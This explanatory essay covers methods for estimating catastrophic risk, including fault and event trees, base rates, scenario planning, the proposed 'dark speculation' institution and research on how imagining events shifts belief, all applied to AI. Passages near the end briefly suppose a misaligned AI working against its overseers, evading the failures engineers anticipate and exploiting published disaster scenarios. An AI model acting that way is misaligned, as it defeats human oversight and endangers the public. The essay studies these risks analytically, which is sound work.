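# Judging whether a technology leads to catastrophe: scenario trees, base rates and the limits of intuition

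## What has to be judged, and the tools for judging it

Catastrophic risk assessment is the attempt to estimate how likely a technology or an experiment is to cause a kind of disaster that has not yet happened. Scientists and governments have attempted it for nuclear weapons, power reactors and high-energy physics experiments, and the most disputed case today is artificial intelligence (AI). Assessors have no past cases to count, unlike an insurer estimating the risk of house fires, and people must make decisions about the technology before they know whether it will cause a disaster.

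Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts on a standing survey panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Hubinger's figure is at least five times the panel's figure for 2050, and the disagreement is larger than that ratio because he was estimating a narrower event over a shorter period. Extinction would count as a catastrophe under the panel's definition, so a consistent forecaster must give catastrophe at least as high a probability as extinction.

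Harford recounts a remedy for vague experts from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting: tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Waiting doesn't help with forecasts of human extinction. Nobody would be left to score a forecast that came true. If the deadline passes without extinction, that doesn't show that a forecaster who said 10% was wrong, because a 10% forecast implies a 90% chance of survival. A government that must decide now whether to restrict a technology also can't wait ten years for a score.

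### Catastrophes, scenarios and trees

A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which is now more than 800 million people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. In a village of 500 people, an epidemic that killed 50 would correspond to a global catastrophe, and the survivors could rebuild. The loss would be existential if everyone died, or if the villagers fell under a tyranny that neither they nor their descendants could ever throw off, even if it killed no one.

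In public argument, people often conflate the two under the label p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that some speakers mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Sources can also describe the same estimate differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a figure as high as 25%, which Scribner reports as the chance of a catastrophic outcome and the Forecasting Research Institute reports as the chance of human extinction.

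A scenario is one described sequence of events leading from the present to an outcome. For example, someone has a job interview at nine, but the car does not start, the bus comes late, and the panel has left by the time the candidate arrives. This scenario covers one way to miss the interview and leaves out all the others, such as turning up on the wrong day.

An event tree starts from an event and branches forward to its possible outcomes. If the event is that the car does not start, the first branch is whether the bus comes on time or late. If it comes late, the next branch is whether the panel has waited or left. The tree has three endings: the candidate arrives on time, arrives late but gets the interview, or misses it.

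A fault tree works backward from a failure to the combinations of causes that would produce it. For example, a tree with "missed interview" at the top might have two causes below it, coming on the wrong day or arriving after the panel has left, either of which is enough. The late arrival requires a dead car, a late bus and an impatient panel together. Engineers draw an OR gate where any one cause is enough and an AND gate where all must occur. Writers on catastrophe call the first kind of outcome disjunctive and the second conjunctive. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether catastrophe would be disjunctive or conjunctive.

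Event trees and fault trees serve different purposes, though analysts sometimes treat them as equivalent. Event trees are better for following a process through time, and fault trees for finding the ways a system can fail and simplifying them, according to *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984). Either kind can leave something out, so a careful analyst adds a catch-all branch for every cause or path not on the list. For the interview, that branch would cover a burst pipe, a wrong address and anything else nobody thought of.

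### Probability as degree of belief

Some probabilities can be calculated by counting past events, while others have to be estimated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) compared the dangers of reactors with more familiar ones. Motor accidents had killed 55,791 Americans in a year, so each person's yearly chance of dying in one was about one in 4,000. The same table listed an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident as one in 5 billion. Reactor risks had to be "estimated, rather than measured", because no commercial plant in the country had yet released significant radioactivity in an accident.

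A probability of this second sort is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 20% probability should think it fair to stake one pound on rain for a chance to win four. Two people with different information can hold different probabilities without either having made a mistake. But each person's own probabilities must be consistent with one another, which is why extinction cannot be more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

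A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) contrasts asking whether the Democrats will win the next election with asking how a win would change the chances of a stock market crash. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked conditional questions. The median expert gave an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progress to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. To turn these figures into an overall probability, an expert would also have to estimate how likely each pace of progress is.

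Conditional probabilities are what an analyst multiplies along a path. The chain rule for three events is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Let A be the car failing to start, which has a chance of 1 in 50 on a winter morning. Let B be the bus running late. Buses on this route run late 1 day in 10, but the cold that kills car batteries also slows buses, so the chance is 1 in 4 on mornings when the car fails. Let C be the panel leaving before a late candidate arrives, which has a chance of 1 in 2. The chance of the whole scenario is 1/50 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 1 in 400. Using the everyday figure for the bus would give 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the chances gives the exact answer for any events, but only if each number takes the earlier events as given.

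When either of two causes is enough to produce an outcome, the probability that at least one occurs is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both occur: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Adding another path to the same ending therefore never lowers the probability of that ending, whereas adding a step to a story never raises the probability of the story. A long, detailed scenario can be very unlikely even though the disaster it ends in is not.

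### Base rates and calibration

Another way to estimate a probability is to look at how often the outcome occurred in comparable past cases, without tracing the steps that lead to it. This frequency is the base rate, and the set of cases is the reference class. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) used a base rate for natural pandemics. It counted four large ones in the last 100 years: COVID, HIV/AIDS and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. If the chance is 4% each year, the chance of a decade without a pandemic is 0.96^10, or about 66.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 33.5%. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 fell just outside the 100 years, and including it would raise the estimate to about 40%.

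This is the outside view, which judges a case from the record of similar cases. The inside view judges a case from its own details, which here might include new vaccines or the state of disease surveillance. Samotsvety's forecasters gave individual estimates from 10% to 30%, which combined to 22%, rather than simply adopting the base rate. For AI, the hard part is choosing a reference class. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected benchmarks from several classes and had to separate risks that are present every year, such as asteroid strikes, from risks that come from a single event, such as the creation of a new technology.

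A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Nobody can check this on a single forecast, but researchers can check it over hundreds of questions, and they use such records to identify superforecasters, people with an exceptionally accurate history on short-range questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that too few questions about the arrival of human-level AI have been resolved to build such a record. A good record on elections and oil prices is some evidence of sound judgment about catastrophe, but how much is an open question.

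### Two traditions: scenarios and risk assessment

Herman Kahn, an American strategist, worked on nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Planners there had almost no history to learn from, because the only nuclear attacks had been the two US bombings of Japan, when no other country had nuclear weapons. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) argued that scenarios can serve as artificial case histories where real examples are few. Writing one forces an analyst to work through details that are easy to miss in abstract discussion, and can give them a feel for the branching points where a critical choice changes the course of events. Critics objected that the scenarios were paranoid, or so unrealistic that they misled people. Kahn replied that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and that an unrealistic scenario does not discredit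 the method. The first reply holds only if readers also avoid treating the scenario as a prediction.

Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adapted the approach to business. Since 1965 Shell had used a computer-driven planning system that looked six years ahead and got a lot wrong even over that period, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013). American scenario writers by then attached probabilities to their outcomes. Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, who shaped the work at Shell, avoided this and wanted scenarios above all to be plausible.

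One of Shell's 1972 scenarios assumed that oil would stay plentiful, as most managers expected. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, called it the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was in exploration, where every oil province would have to yield the reserves the scenario required. Shell's own staff gave each province a 30% chance of doing so, but only a very small chance that all of them would. (For three provinces with independent odds, the chance would be under 3%.) The second miracle was that the producing countries would pump oil at their customers' convenience, and the third was that no war or accident would interrupt supply. Managers who read the scenario could see how much their expectations took for granted.

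Other scenarios in the set had the oil supply disrupted in 1975; the disruption came in the autumn of 1973. But Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. He concluded that his real task was to change how managers saw the world. Wack was an insider describing his own success, and one success would not show that scenarios can reliably forecast events, but he did not present them as a forecasting method.

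The second tradition, probabilistic risk assessment, developed among officials who could already describe a catastrophe and wanted to know how likely it was. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes attempts over the following decade to estimate the probability of such an accident. One contractor, working from sparse operating data, could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation. Another estimate was between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. Operating experience was too limited to settle the question. By 1975 commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, but even if the true rate were one melt in 500 reactor-years,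 the chance of seeing none in that time would have been about two in three.

Engineers got around this problem by breaking the accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to be counted. Bell Labs had created fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later led the *Reactor Safety Study*, which took 60 people three years. His team used event trees to lay out thousands of accident paths from an initial failure. They drew a fault tree for each safety system on a path and calculated the system's chance of failure from data on pumps, pipes, valves and mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. Finally, they combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census figures.

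The published totals illustrate the chain rule. The team put a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, an accident with ten or more early deaths at 1 in 3 million, and one with a thousand or more at 1 in 100 million. Dividing each figure by the one before it shows that a melt has a 1 in 150 chance of causing ten or more early deaths, and that an accident which does so has a 3 in 100 chance of causing a thousand or more. A reader who distrusts the final figure can check each step for a probability that looks too low. The reader can also ask what the chain omits, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that there was "no way of proving" that the team had considered every accident sequence that mattered. In 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary containing these totals.

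Scenarios were used to prepare people's thinking and trees to produce numbers, and people who assess AI now want both. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, recommend mapping the causal pathways to harm and then estimating the likelihood and severity of each. They also warn that the classical method assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance, which is reasonable for a cooling system but doubtful for a general-purpose AI that people use in open-ended settings. Sarma and colleagues lean towards the older use of scenarios, observing that defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability. This is sound advice when preparation requires little sacrifice, but when it means halting or forbidding something valuable, somebody has to estimate how likely the harm is.

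An analyst first states the question, with a definite outcome and a date, and then searches for paths that lead there. Imagining a path can change how likely it seems, so the analyst has to allow for that before putting probabilities on the branches. Some branches stop short of catastrophe, so the endings must be judged separately. Base rates then provide a check from outside the tree. If the answer comes out very small, the analyst must also account for model uncertainty, the chance that the argument or calculation behind a probability is itself mistaken. The past record of forecasters helps show how far to trust the result. Only then can the analyst decide how much weight an argument for doom deserves, and how much scenario reasoning can establish.

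## Stating the question and finding the paths

### One vague question, several answers

Two people who disagree about whether AI will "end badly" may be answering different questions. Before estimating a probability, the analyst has to specify the outcome and its size, the deadline, how large a part AI must play, and which policies to assume.

Thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe vary widely. Jackson and colleagues report that California's law on advanced AI treats a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses "catastrophic" for widespread harm such as several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. The threshold for a global catastrophe is about 800 million deaths,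 16 million times California's figure.

Counting deaths also leaves out some bad outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation, and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any meaningful influence over its future, possibly while living in prosperity. Each needs its own argument. A case for extinction must explain why people scattered across the world, in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive or adapt. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster, as people gradually hand over decisions, but the argument must show why they could never take those decisions back.

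The table applies four definitions to five imagined outcomes.

| Outcome | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order | Death of a tenth of humanity | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack costs $2 billion and kills no one | Yes | No | No | No |
| A pandemic kills 20 million people and societies recover | Yes | Yes | No | No |
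| A war kills a billion people and societies recover | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone lives in comfort, but humanity loses control of its future for good | Depends on the damage | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row implies that a forecaster can, without contradiction, give existential catastrophe a higher probability than the death of a tenth of humanity. Someone who puts them at 5% and 3% only has to believe that at least 2 of the 5 percentage points come from outcomes in which less than a tenth of humanity dies.

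Deadlines matter just as much. If the chance of some disaster stays at 0.1% a year from 2027 onwards, the chance that it happens is about 2.4% by the end of 2050 and about 7.1% by the end of 2100.

Jackson and colleagues note that it is hard to say how far AI, rather than the people using it, was responsible for an incident. If terrorists start a pandemic after using a chatbot to summarise some papers, forecasters may disagree about whether it counts as an AI catastrophe. A stricter version of the question would include only events that would not have happened without AI. The analyst must also say whether the estimate is the total risk or the risk AI adds. If AI raises the chance of an engineered pandemic from 1% to 1.5% a decade, the total risk is 1.5% and AI adds 0.5 percentage points.

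Finally, a forecast depends on what governments do. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% without new restrictions and 2% with them, and restrictions are as likely as not. The overall chance is then 6%. Two forecasters who agree on all these numbers may still give different forecasts, because one assumes no new restrictions and says 10%, while the other allows for both possibilities and says 6%. A minister deciding whether to restrict AI needs the 10% and the 2%. The 6% is of little use because it already includes a guess about what the minister will do.

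With these choices made, "Will AI end badly?" might become "If governments add no restrictions to those now in force, will an event that would not have happened without AI kill at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050?" The wording is clumsy, but two people who answer it differently disagree about what would happen, not about what the question means.

### Searching forwards and backwards

A forward search starts from something that exists, or soon could, and traces what might happen next. Chin maps six kinds of AI risk this way, separating the hazard (a potential source of harm) from the event and its consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The same capabilities are useful in medical research, so the path also requires someone who wants to do harm and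 has access to the model. Each added step is another point where someone could block the path.

This approach suits a specific new technology, such as a model that a company is about to release. But the tree grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no branch points in a row give 1,024 endings, most of them harmless, and the analyst can still miss a catastrophe that starts somewhere else.

A backward search starts from the failure. As *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* explains, engineers put a "top event", such as a fire protection system failing to respond to a fire, at the head of the tree. They divide it into more detailed causes, such as the water deluge system not activating, and stop when they reach the failures of individual components.

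Once they have the tree, they can look for its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. The missed job interview had two minimal cut sets. One was having the wrong day, and the other was the combination of three mishaps that led to the late arrival. A cut set with one member means that a single failure can cause the top event, with no other safeguard to prevent it. The tree can also show a shared cause, such as a power cut that disables both the alarm and the pump.

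NASA for a time preferred failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers take each part of a system and work out what its failure would do. This method covers individual parts thoroughly, but a disaster that requires several failures together is easier to find with a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works back to its causes. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency recognised the importance of fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment only after the 1986 Challenger accident, in which a space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch.

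Backward search is the better choice when the outcome is clear but its origin is not. It works less well for AI than for pumps, because an engineer tracing a pump failure can stop at a valve, since valves have failure records. An analyst who reaches "governments fail to intervene" can keep dividing it into smaller political failures without ever finding one whose frequency anyone has recorded.

Assessors can also check the paths they find in one direction against those they find in the other. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others in which assessors work through a fixed index of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and what it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and consider what could go wrong both if the system is good at a task and if it is bad at it. An index with broad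 enough headings makes assessors consider possibilities they would not have thought of.

### Premortems, two drivers and games

Trees work best when the analyst already has some idea of the parts. When a group has settled on a plan and its members are reluctant to criticise it, a premortem may reveal more ways the plan could fail. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. Suppose a ministry plans to let an AI system balance the national power grid. The chair tells the group that it is March 2031, the system has been running for two years, and half the country has just spent three weeks without electricity. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why it happened. The chair then collects one reason from each person in turn until the lists run out, and the group decides which reasons call for changing the plan.

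Because the chair has declared the failure a fact, an engineer can answer the question by mentioning a weak backup system without seeming disloyal. Having participants write alone also keeps the first speaker from setting the subject for everyone else. The resulting list of causes doesn't show how likely they are. The exercise may even distort people's judgment of likelihood, since explaining an imagined event can make it seem more probable.

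When nobody knows what conditions a plan will face, planners often choose two uncertain factors that would make a large difference and draw them as the axes of a square. For AI, these might be the speed of progress (slow or fast) and control of the strongest systems (held by a few organisations or spread among many). Each corner of the square is the setting for a story. With fast progress and few controllers, the story might be about a seizure of power, whereas fast progress with many controllers makes misuse by small groups more prominent. A government can then ask which of its policies would work in all four settings.

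The method is good for testing a policy but poor for finding the exact mechanism of a failure. Its four corners are the same size, which can wrongly suggest that each has a 25% chance. If progress tends to be fastest when a few rich companies control it, one corner may be very unlikely. The scenarios also leave out anything that isn't on an axis, such as a war over Taiwan, unless somebody adds it.

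Tabletop games are the better choice when the outcome depends on people reacting to one another. Players act as governments, companies or attackers, and a referee tells them the results of their moves. A lone author tends to give every character the author's own ideas, whereas an opposing player has reasons to do something the author would not like.

RAND ran an exercise of this kind, described in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers played malicious groups planning biological attacks. The study, published in 2024, found that a language model made little appreciable difference to their ability to produce viable plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have settled on something deadlier or found other ways to use the models. The result also applies only to the models and players in the exercise, and models have improved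 a great deal since. Games can reveal paths to disaster, but the share of games that end in disaster is not its probability, because the organisers choose the starting position and usually choose a dangerous one.

### Dark speculation

All these methods produce scenarios but no probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues propose, under the name dark speculation, a standing institution that would produce both. One group would write detailed scenarios of catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters, who decide what an insurer should charge for a risk, would estimate the likelihood of each scenario and the damage it would do.

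Their model is an exercise from the US federal terrorism insurance programme, in which the government sends insurers an imaginary attack and asks what it would cost them. In one example, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, and a light south-westerly wind carries the contamination about 10 kilometres. No such attack has happened, but because the scenario specifies the place, hour and wind, an insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area and estimate the property damage, lost business and medical claims. It could not do this for a scenario as vague as "a terrorist attack in a large city".

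Dark speculation would add a probability to the loss and repeat the exercise indefinitely. In each round, a public or private agency writes a scenario as a sequence of actions by people, machines and nature. Ideally, the scenario includes at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster, so that it suggests a safeguard. The underwriters estimate the chance of the event in a given period and the loss if it occurs, while keeping up with real events. The agency combines the new estimates with the earlier ones, publishes the scenario and the revised total, and begins another scenario.

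The purpose is to imagine events that would otherwise stay in the category Carpenter and colleagues call *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". They want to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

They express the gain in a formula. Suppose the underwriters give a scenario a yearly frequency λ and an average loss ξ, so the expected loss is λξ a year. An analyst who does no systematic speculation has a probability π of noticing the danger anyway. On average, that analyst's estimate falls short by (1 − π)λξ. With a frequency of 1 in 500 a year and a loss of $100 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If the analyst had a 1 in 4 chance of noticing the danger, the average shortfall is $150 million a year.

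The formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimate, which may be wrong. If the true frequency were 1 in 50,000, the expected loss would be $2 million, and the analyst who ignored the scenario would be much closer to the truth than the underwriters. So the argument for the scheme depends on how accurately the underwriters estimate frequencies.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the scenario writers apart from the underwriters because someone who has spent weeks making a disaster plausible is badly placed to judge how improbable it is. Underwriters who had no part in writing the scenario can treat it sceptically and give it a very low frequency. Carpenter and colleagues worry that a single inflated scenario could push the total past a red line, the level of expected loss at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. Such a false alarm is more likely in the early rounds,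 when there are few other scenarios to dilute it.

The protection works only if the underwriters' errors about frequency get smaller as the imagined disaster gets bigger. Carpenter and colleagues state this condition but do not test it. The errors could plausibly get larger instead, because insurers have long experience of fires and hurricanes and none of human extinction. If the underwriters share the writers' fears, separating the groups achieves little.

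Carpenter and colleagues admit several other limits. The estimated prices can't be checked against real catastrophes, because none occur. They assume in their model that the resulting errors cancel out on average, which makes the estimates noisier but not systematically wrong. They also treat disasters as independent, though real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness, and a failed power grid can bring down transport and finance. Scenario writers may favour events that are dramatic or familiar. They will also fail to imagine some dangers, which an institution proud of its long list could underestimate.

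Publishing the scenarios also carries risks. Malicious people could learn from them, and a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those of its overseers, might choose harmful actions because nobody had written about them. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some of the work private, though this makes it harder for outsiders to improve. They also warn regulators not to impose the harshest rules merely because an exercise has produced a scenario in which the world ends.

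### The missing branches

Jackson and colleagues brought 22 experts together for a workshop on AI risk modelling, and in their 2026 account of the unsolved problems they emphasise how hard it is to know whether the important scenarios have been covered. There is no objective test of when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where specialists have catalogued attackers' methods for years. Participants suspected that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, because they add up only the paths that somebody chose to model. A lower bound can help to compare two safeguards, but it cannot show that a system is safe.

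Adding detail to a model does not necessarily help. A model with 5 uncertain quantities has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and a model with 10 has 45. Most modellers assume that the quantities are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Participants could not say how to validate a model of events that have never happened. They did see value in using several models built on different assumptions. Two models may give very different estimates of the annual damage and still rank the same safeguard first.

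The sum over the listed paths is a lower bound only if the estimates for those paths are not too high. A famous experiment suggests that when some paths are left out, people give higher estimates for the listed ones.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how people judge an incomplete tree. They describe the design in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Three groups of college students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. One group saw the full version, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The other two groups each saw a version with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities. The students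 then imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and divided them among the branches they had been shown.

Students with the full tree gave the catch-all branch 7.8 of the 100 cases, and gave the starting system, ignition and mischief 39 between them. A group that never saw those three branches should therefore have given the catch-all 46.8, six times as much, but gave it only twice as much. They put no more than about a fifth of the missing cases in the catch-all, where they belonged, and the rest in the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems.

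The experimenters repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, and found them almost as insensitive as the students. In another study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all. The 1978 paper also reports that splitting one branch into two made people give that kind of fault more importance. Adding detail to the tree as a whole had only a small effect.

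There are three possible reasons why so little moved. People may not think of causes that the diagram leaves out. They may assume that someone who knows about cars drew the diagram and included the main causes. Or they may file an ignition fault under "other engine problems" because the categories are vague. The mechanics' results make ignorance an unlikely explanation. Misfiling alone would not make people think that fewer cars fail to start, so people seem either to have overlooked some of the missing causes or to have found them less credible because the diagram didn't show them.

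The experiment shows that the groups were inconsistent with one another, but not which of them was right. People who cite it against low estimates of risk sometimes forget this. The full tree may have led students to blame vandals too often. Splitting a branch also raises its share, so somebody who wants a technology to look dangerous can draw twelve small branches where a critic would draw three. The catch-all branch needs a number, but the length of the list is no guide to what that number should be.

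One rough way to estimate how many paths exist is to have two teams list them independently. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by a similar method, marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one team finds 20 paths, the other finds 15 and 10 are on both lists, the estimate is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30 paths. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. Teams with the same training will find too many of the same paths, which makes the estimate too low, and a count of paths doesn't directly measure their probability. Still, if two expert teams' lists barely overlap, neither list is close to complete.

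Past failures offer another check. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, and a congressional committee blamed the engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved the serious problems that came up during construction. Slovic and colleagues point out that builders typically did not calculate a failure probability for a new dam, though about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled. That rate includes failures from causes nobody had listed. An engineer whose tree gave 1 in 100,000 would have had good reason to look for missing branches.

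### Lists that only seem complete

The most extreme way to neglect the catch-all branch is to give it zero probability. Someone lists the ways a disaster could happen, finds a fault in each, and concludes that the disaster cannot happen, treating their failure to think of another way as proof that there isn't one. *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "exhaustive free association".

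The post describes a group of forecasters who considered how AI might kill everyone. By its account, they listed pandemics, nuclear war and chemical weapons, and decided that none was particularly likely to work. Each judgment might be correct, but the list seems to come from disasters people already know about, and there is no reason to expect it to include everything that could kill humanity.

Ruling out every item on a list is a sound argument when the list is complete. For example, a doctor who has excluded three of the four blood types (A, B, AB and O) knows that the patient has the fourth. We can check this by asking why we think the list is complete. If the only reason is that nobody could think of anything else, the list needs a catch-all branch with its own probability.

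Dividing the possibilities differently often exposes paths that a list of known disasters has missed. The analyst can list what human life requires, such as breathable air, a tolerable temperature, and water and land for growing food, and consider how each could be lost. This brings in slow processes that look nothing like an attack, such as industry expanding until it has taken the farmland, though it does not show that they are likely. Dividing catastrophes into those that someone intends and those that nobody intends covers every case by logic alone, but each half is so broad that the analyst still has to look for specific paths within it.

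There is a fair reply to all this. A search that finds nothing is still evidence, and someone who treats it as worthless could never be reassured about anything. How much evidence it provides depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a workable path to catastrophe exists, and s the chance that the search would find one if it did. If the search fails, the probability falls to

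p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a path to catastrophe exists. If a search that had an 80% chance of finding an existing path turns up nothing, the probability falls to about 17%. If the search had only a 20% chance of finding one, the probability falls to about 44%. A mechanic who has checked every system in a car for a fault has done the first kind of search, while a dozen forecasters who have talked for an afternoon about a technology that does not yet exist have probably done something closer to the second.

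An organiser can get some evidence of how likely a team is to find the paths to a failure by giving it descriptions of older systems as they stood before little-known accidents, and seeing how often it finds the path each accident took. A good score would carry over only partly to an AI that was working against its overseers, because a capable adversary, unlike a faulty valve, would have a reason to avoid the failures that engineers have thought of.

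That argument is limited too, because it applies to any list, however long and careful, and so cannot by itself show whether the catch-all should get 1% or 50%. People also overlook obstacles and rescues as well as routes to disaster, so a forecaster who adds probability for unlisted ways to fail should also consider how often an unlisted obstacle would stop the paths already on the list.

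## How imagining a story changes belief in it

People who work through a story in detail often come to find it more believable. Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed a reason in *The Simulation Heuristic*. Someone who wonders whether the US will send troops to secure the Saudi oilfields within ten years has no record of such events to count. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that the person instead imagines how events might unfold from the present, and judges the likelihood of an intervention by how easily those events lead to one.

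In a study of which changes people imagine easily, students read a story about a banker, Mr Jones, who dies when a drugged teenager drives a truck into his car at a crossing. In one version, Jones left work at his usual time but took an unusual route. In the other, he took his usual route but left early. The students completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might. When the route was unusual, 33 answers changed the route and 2 changed the time. When the time was unusual, 16 changed the time and 8 changed the route. Nobody wrote that Jones would have lived if he had reached the crossing two or three seconds earlier, though that was also true.

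People seem to find it easy to imagine a return to normal, which Kahneman and Tversky compared to skiing downhill, and they rarely add a surprise. A scenario therefore feels convincing when each step follows naturally from the one before. Based on informal observation, Kahneman and Tversky also suggested that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. If so, people would find a chain of ten steps with an 80% chance each more believable than a chain of two steps with a 50% chance each, even though the longer chain is less likely (about 11%, compared with 25%).

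They expected this way of judging to cause two kinds of error, though research was lacking on both. First, people would overestimate the chance of outcomes that come about through dramatic turning points and underestimate those that arrive by slow change. For AI, that would mean too much attention to a sudden attack and too little to humanity gradually handing over its decisions. Second, people would give too much weight to events with one plausible story and too little to events that could happen in many ways, each unlikely. If a safeguard can fail in 50 independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 40%, even though each story of failure sounds far-fetched.

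### Imagining an outcome, and failing to

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested the idea before the 1976 US presidential election by having 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. Some students also had to explain the victory they imagined, but this made no difference, so imagining it was enough. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

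Imagining an event can affect what people do. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked some homeowners to imagine enjoying cable television and gave others a packet of information about it. Those who had imagined having it were more likely to request a free trial and eventually to subscribe, as Thomas, Hannula and Loftus (2006) report in *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour*. In other parts of the study, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that these events could happen to them.

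Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, a reprint of a 1985 paper, asked what happens when the imagining goes badly. People in their experiment imagined having a disease. When the symptoms were easy to picture, imagining them raised the judged chance of catching the disease. When the symptoms were hard to picture, the attempt lowered it. (A headache is easy to picture, for example, and an inflamed liver is not.)

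Imagination can therefore push an estimate of catastrophe either way. A reader of a fluent story about an engineered pandemic may raise their estimate because the scenes are easy to picture. Someone who tries to imagine how an AI could permanently end human control may lower their estimate because they get stuck after the second step. Neither person has necessarily learned anything about the danger. None of these experiments involved global catastrophe, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but people can judge an unprecedented event only by imagining it.

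### Details that make a story more believable

Adding a step to a story can make it seem more probable, even though the added step can't make it so. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the best-known demonstration, in which students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. Most ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

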